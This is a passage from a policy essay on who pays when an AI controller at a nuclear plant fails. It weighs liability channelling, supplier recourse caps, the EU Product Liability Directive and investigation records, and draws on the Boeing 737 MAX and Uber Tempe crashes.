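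Suppliers gain too. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the NRC, explain that Congress wanted to ensure funds for the public and to remove a barrier to private companies. A firm that earns €2 million from a control system will not accept a €200 million risk.

India made suppliers more liable in 2010, when a new law let nuclear plant operators recover compensation from a supplier of defective equipment even if the contract did not provide for it. American and French companies signed no contracts to build reactors there over the next fifteen years. Parliament replaced the law in December 2025 and dropped the provision. This is some evidence that supplier liability deters companies, but price and land were also obstacles, and Russia kept building reactors there throughout.

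Critics reply that a company which does not pay for accidents has less reason to prevent them. The figures below are invented, with an unrealistically high accident rate to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose an extra test costs the developer €100,000 and cuts the chance of a €200 million accident over the contract's life from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The test prevents an average of €200,000 in damage (0.001 × €200 million), so it is worth doing. But a developer interested only in money compares the cost of the test with its own expected saving:

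- without recourse, it saves nothing;
- with recourse capped at €20 million, it saves €20,000; and
- with recourse of €100 million, it saves €100,000 and breaks even.

The capped clause would therefore not give the developer enough financial reason to run the test. Raising the cap helps only if the developer can pay the higher amount, since a company worth €30 million cannot lose more than that. Real developers also care about their reputation and future sales, and their engineers do not want to hurt anyone. These are good reasons to expect some care, but they are weakest when a fault is easy to hide.

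Regulatory penalties can work better because they do not depend on a rare accident. If Country A fined the developer €300,000 for skipping a required test, and caught half of the developers that skipped it, the expected fine would be €150,000, more than the test costs. But the regulator has to know which tests to require and be able to collect the fine from a company in Country B.

**Developer insurance** makes more money available to pay claims under a recourse clause, and a good insurer would inspect the developer's work before setting a price. However, insurers have almost no record of accidents caused by AI controllers to help them set premiums. Ordinary policies may not help either, since the Congressional Research Service notes that all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. The developer would need special cover, and if the premium did not depend on how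 carefully the developer tested its system, the insurance would weaken the incentive the clause was meant to create.

Country A should keep channelling, because the critics' argument is about how suppliers behave and does not justify making victims sue suppliers. It should require a recourse clause capped at an amount the developer can insure, with no cap if the developer concealed a known fault. It should use fines to enforce the developer's duties to test and report. The developer would still pay less than the full cost of a serious accident, so the licence holder's own tests remain necessary.

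### When no radiation escapes

In a more likely accident, a bad update shuts down all ten reactors in January, pipes burst, and an elderly resident dies of cold. Channelling does not apply, because the treaties cover only damage from radiation and related losses. Ordinary law applies instead, as it would at a water works or on a power grid, so victims can often sue the developer.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for victims to claim compensation from AI developers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. The developer is also liable for defects in updates it controls, and its contract with the licence holder cannot remove a victim's rights.

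A resident with a burst pipe would find it hard to prove a defect in a neural network. A court can therefore order the developer to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court may also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, so a factory could not use it to recover lost production. It does not cover property used only for business. Developers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence. This could become the main argument in court when an AI behaves in a way nobody has seen before.

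The directive does not apply to nuclear accidents that a treaty already covers. If Country A were in the EU, the developer could therefore owe nothing for a release that contaminated a town, but face claims with no overall cap if a needless shutdown caused the town's pipes to freeze. This is hard to defend as a way of encouraging care, because it gives a developer more reason to avoid needless shutdowns than to avoid a release. That is another reason to keep the AI away from the protection system.

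The United States has no equivalent federal law, and whether software counts as a product varies between states and courts. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This rule would fit a case where an AI unexpectedly opened the wrong valve at a water works, but it would fit less well if the AI had followed a limit the water company had entered incorrectly. If enacted, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

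### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The company had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, although its own analysis had shown that a delay of more than ten seconds could be catastrophic.

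Many organisations had contributed to the crashes, and the consequences for them differed widely.

| Party | Its part in the crashes | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Relied on one sensor and on very fast pilots; did not explain MCAS | A $2.5 billion settlement of a criminal charge in 2021, as well as payments in civil cases |
| Boeing's former chief technical pilot | Accused of misleading the regulator about MCAS | A jury acquitted him in 2022 |
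| US aviation regulator | Delegated much of the certification to Boeing and did not fully understand MCAS | Congress tightened the rules on delegation |
| Lion Air, the Indonesian airline | Let the aircraft fly again after a serious fault on its previous flight | Criticism and safety recommendations |
| American repair company | Supplied Lion Air's sensor, wrongly calibrated | The regulator revoked its certificate |
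| Pilots | Did not regain control amid several alarms | They died, and some commentators blamed them |

Of the $2.5 billion, airlines received $1.77 billion, a fund for victims' families received $500 million, and the government received the rest as a fine. In the Ethiopian civil cases, Boeing accepted responsibility for compensating the families and agreed not to blame the pilots or the airline.

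Investigators continued to disagree about the Ethiopian pilots' performance. Ethiopia's final report focused on MCAS, and the American and French investigators objected that it gave too little coverage to the crew. The objection may be right about the flight, but it does not justify Boeing's design, which depended on surprised pilots responding within seconds.

### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under automatic control killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel to take over if necessary. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not allow for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing. When it detected the danger, it waited a second before acting because Uber had built in a delay to avoid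 braking for false alarms. Uber had also switched off the car manufacturer's emergency braking.

The driver was looking at a phone, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers badly and done too little about their tendency to stop monitoring the automation. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one. The board also criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight of the tests, and noted that the pedestrian, Herzberg, had crossed the road away from a pedestrian crossing.

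Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. A prosecutor found no basis to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Arizona suspended Uber's tests, but no state official faced charges.

### The moral crumple zone

The driver may have been what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human, who takes the blame when an automated system fails despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish developed the idea partly from the Three Mile Island and Air France 447 accidents.

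The Tempe case fits the idea well in criminal law, since the only conviction was of the driver, who had the least power over the car's design. But Elish describes someone with little control, and this driver could have watched the road but didn't. The better criticism is that Uber gave one person a task that people are known to do badly, then did little to check whether the driver was doing it.

The 737 MAX fits this pattern less well. Early comments blamed the pilots, but the blame moved to Boeing as investigators compared two similar crashes and read the company's documents. In both cases the company, not the person at the controls, compensated families. Two famous accidents cannot show how often people are blamed unfairly, but they suggest that the risk of unfair blame is greatest in the first weeks after an accident and in criminal courts, and that evidence about the design can correct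 the first impression.

Some theories of responsibility could make the problem worse. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that whoever accepts a service and acts on it is responsible for that choice. For organisations, this resembles channelling, because the licence holder chose to use the AI. But on the night shift, the same principle would blame a licensed operator who had one minute to approve a command. Burgess warns against looking for a human scapegoat and allows several parties to share responsibility, so the principle also needs to test whether the person had the time, information and authority to refuse.

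Channelling protects the two licensed operators from victims' lawsuits, but not from prosecution or losing their jobs. Country A could protect them further by requiring the regulator to examine the design, staffing and alarms before it disciplines anyone for responding too late.

### What an investigator needs

In Tempe, a camera pointed at the driver, and the police soon released its video. There was no comparable recording of the meetings where Uber decided how the software should brake. An investigator who has good records of the people at the controls but poor records of the designers will tend to find fault with the people at the controls.

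The log of who controlled each reactor is a start. An investigator also needs:

- the original sensor readings and everything the AI received, with reliable times;
- working copies of the AI, the monitor and their settings, and of the previous version;
- what the licensed operators saw and heard, including alarms from the other nine reactors;
- shift rosters, training records and response times in drills;
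- the developer's test results, fault reports from other customers and internal warnings; and
- the licence holder's reasons for accepting the update, and its messages to and from the regulator.

With the working copies, investigators could separate the causes of the leak by replaying the night:

1. They give version 3.2 the recorded readings. If it sends the same commands again, the copy is reliable enough to use.
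2. They give version 3.1 the same readings. If its commands are safe, the update made a difference.
3. They give version 3.2 the readings that a working sensor would have produced. If its commands are now safe, the failure required both the new version and the broken sensor.
4. They simulate a monitor with its own sensor. If it disconnects the AI in time, sharing a sensor was also a cause.

In this example, the developer retrained the model so that it relied too heavily on one sensor, and the licence holder let the monitor share that sensor and accepted the 44 warnings. The replay shows what caused the leak, but how much each company should pay depends on what each knew and what the contract required. For a language-model agent, the replay may fail at the first step unless the licence holder has recorded the random choices the software made.

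Mukherjee and Chang propose a way to infer human fault from an AI's behaviour. They would examine the system's goals, what it could predict and which safeguards it had, as evidence of its makers' intent, foresight and care. They would then map how each person and organisation influenced the result. The safeguards would be the most useful evidence here, since engineers can compare the monitor's design with normal practice. The AI's goals are weaker evidence of intent, because training can produce goals that nobody chose.

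The safety investigation should be separate from claims for compensation. American law bars the use of NTSB accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for people to speak openly. Country A could apply the same rule to the investigator's conclusions and the licensed operators' statements, while letting courts see the logs and test results.

Records also have to be kept for as long as an injured resident can sue, which may be 30 years. The reactor's licence may end before then. Country A should require the licence holder to keep a complete set of records for at least 30 years after any release. The developer should deposit its share of the records with an independent party in Country A whenever it delivers an update, because after an accident its lawyers may advise it to hand over as little as possible.
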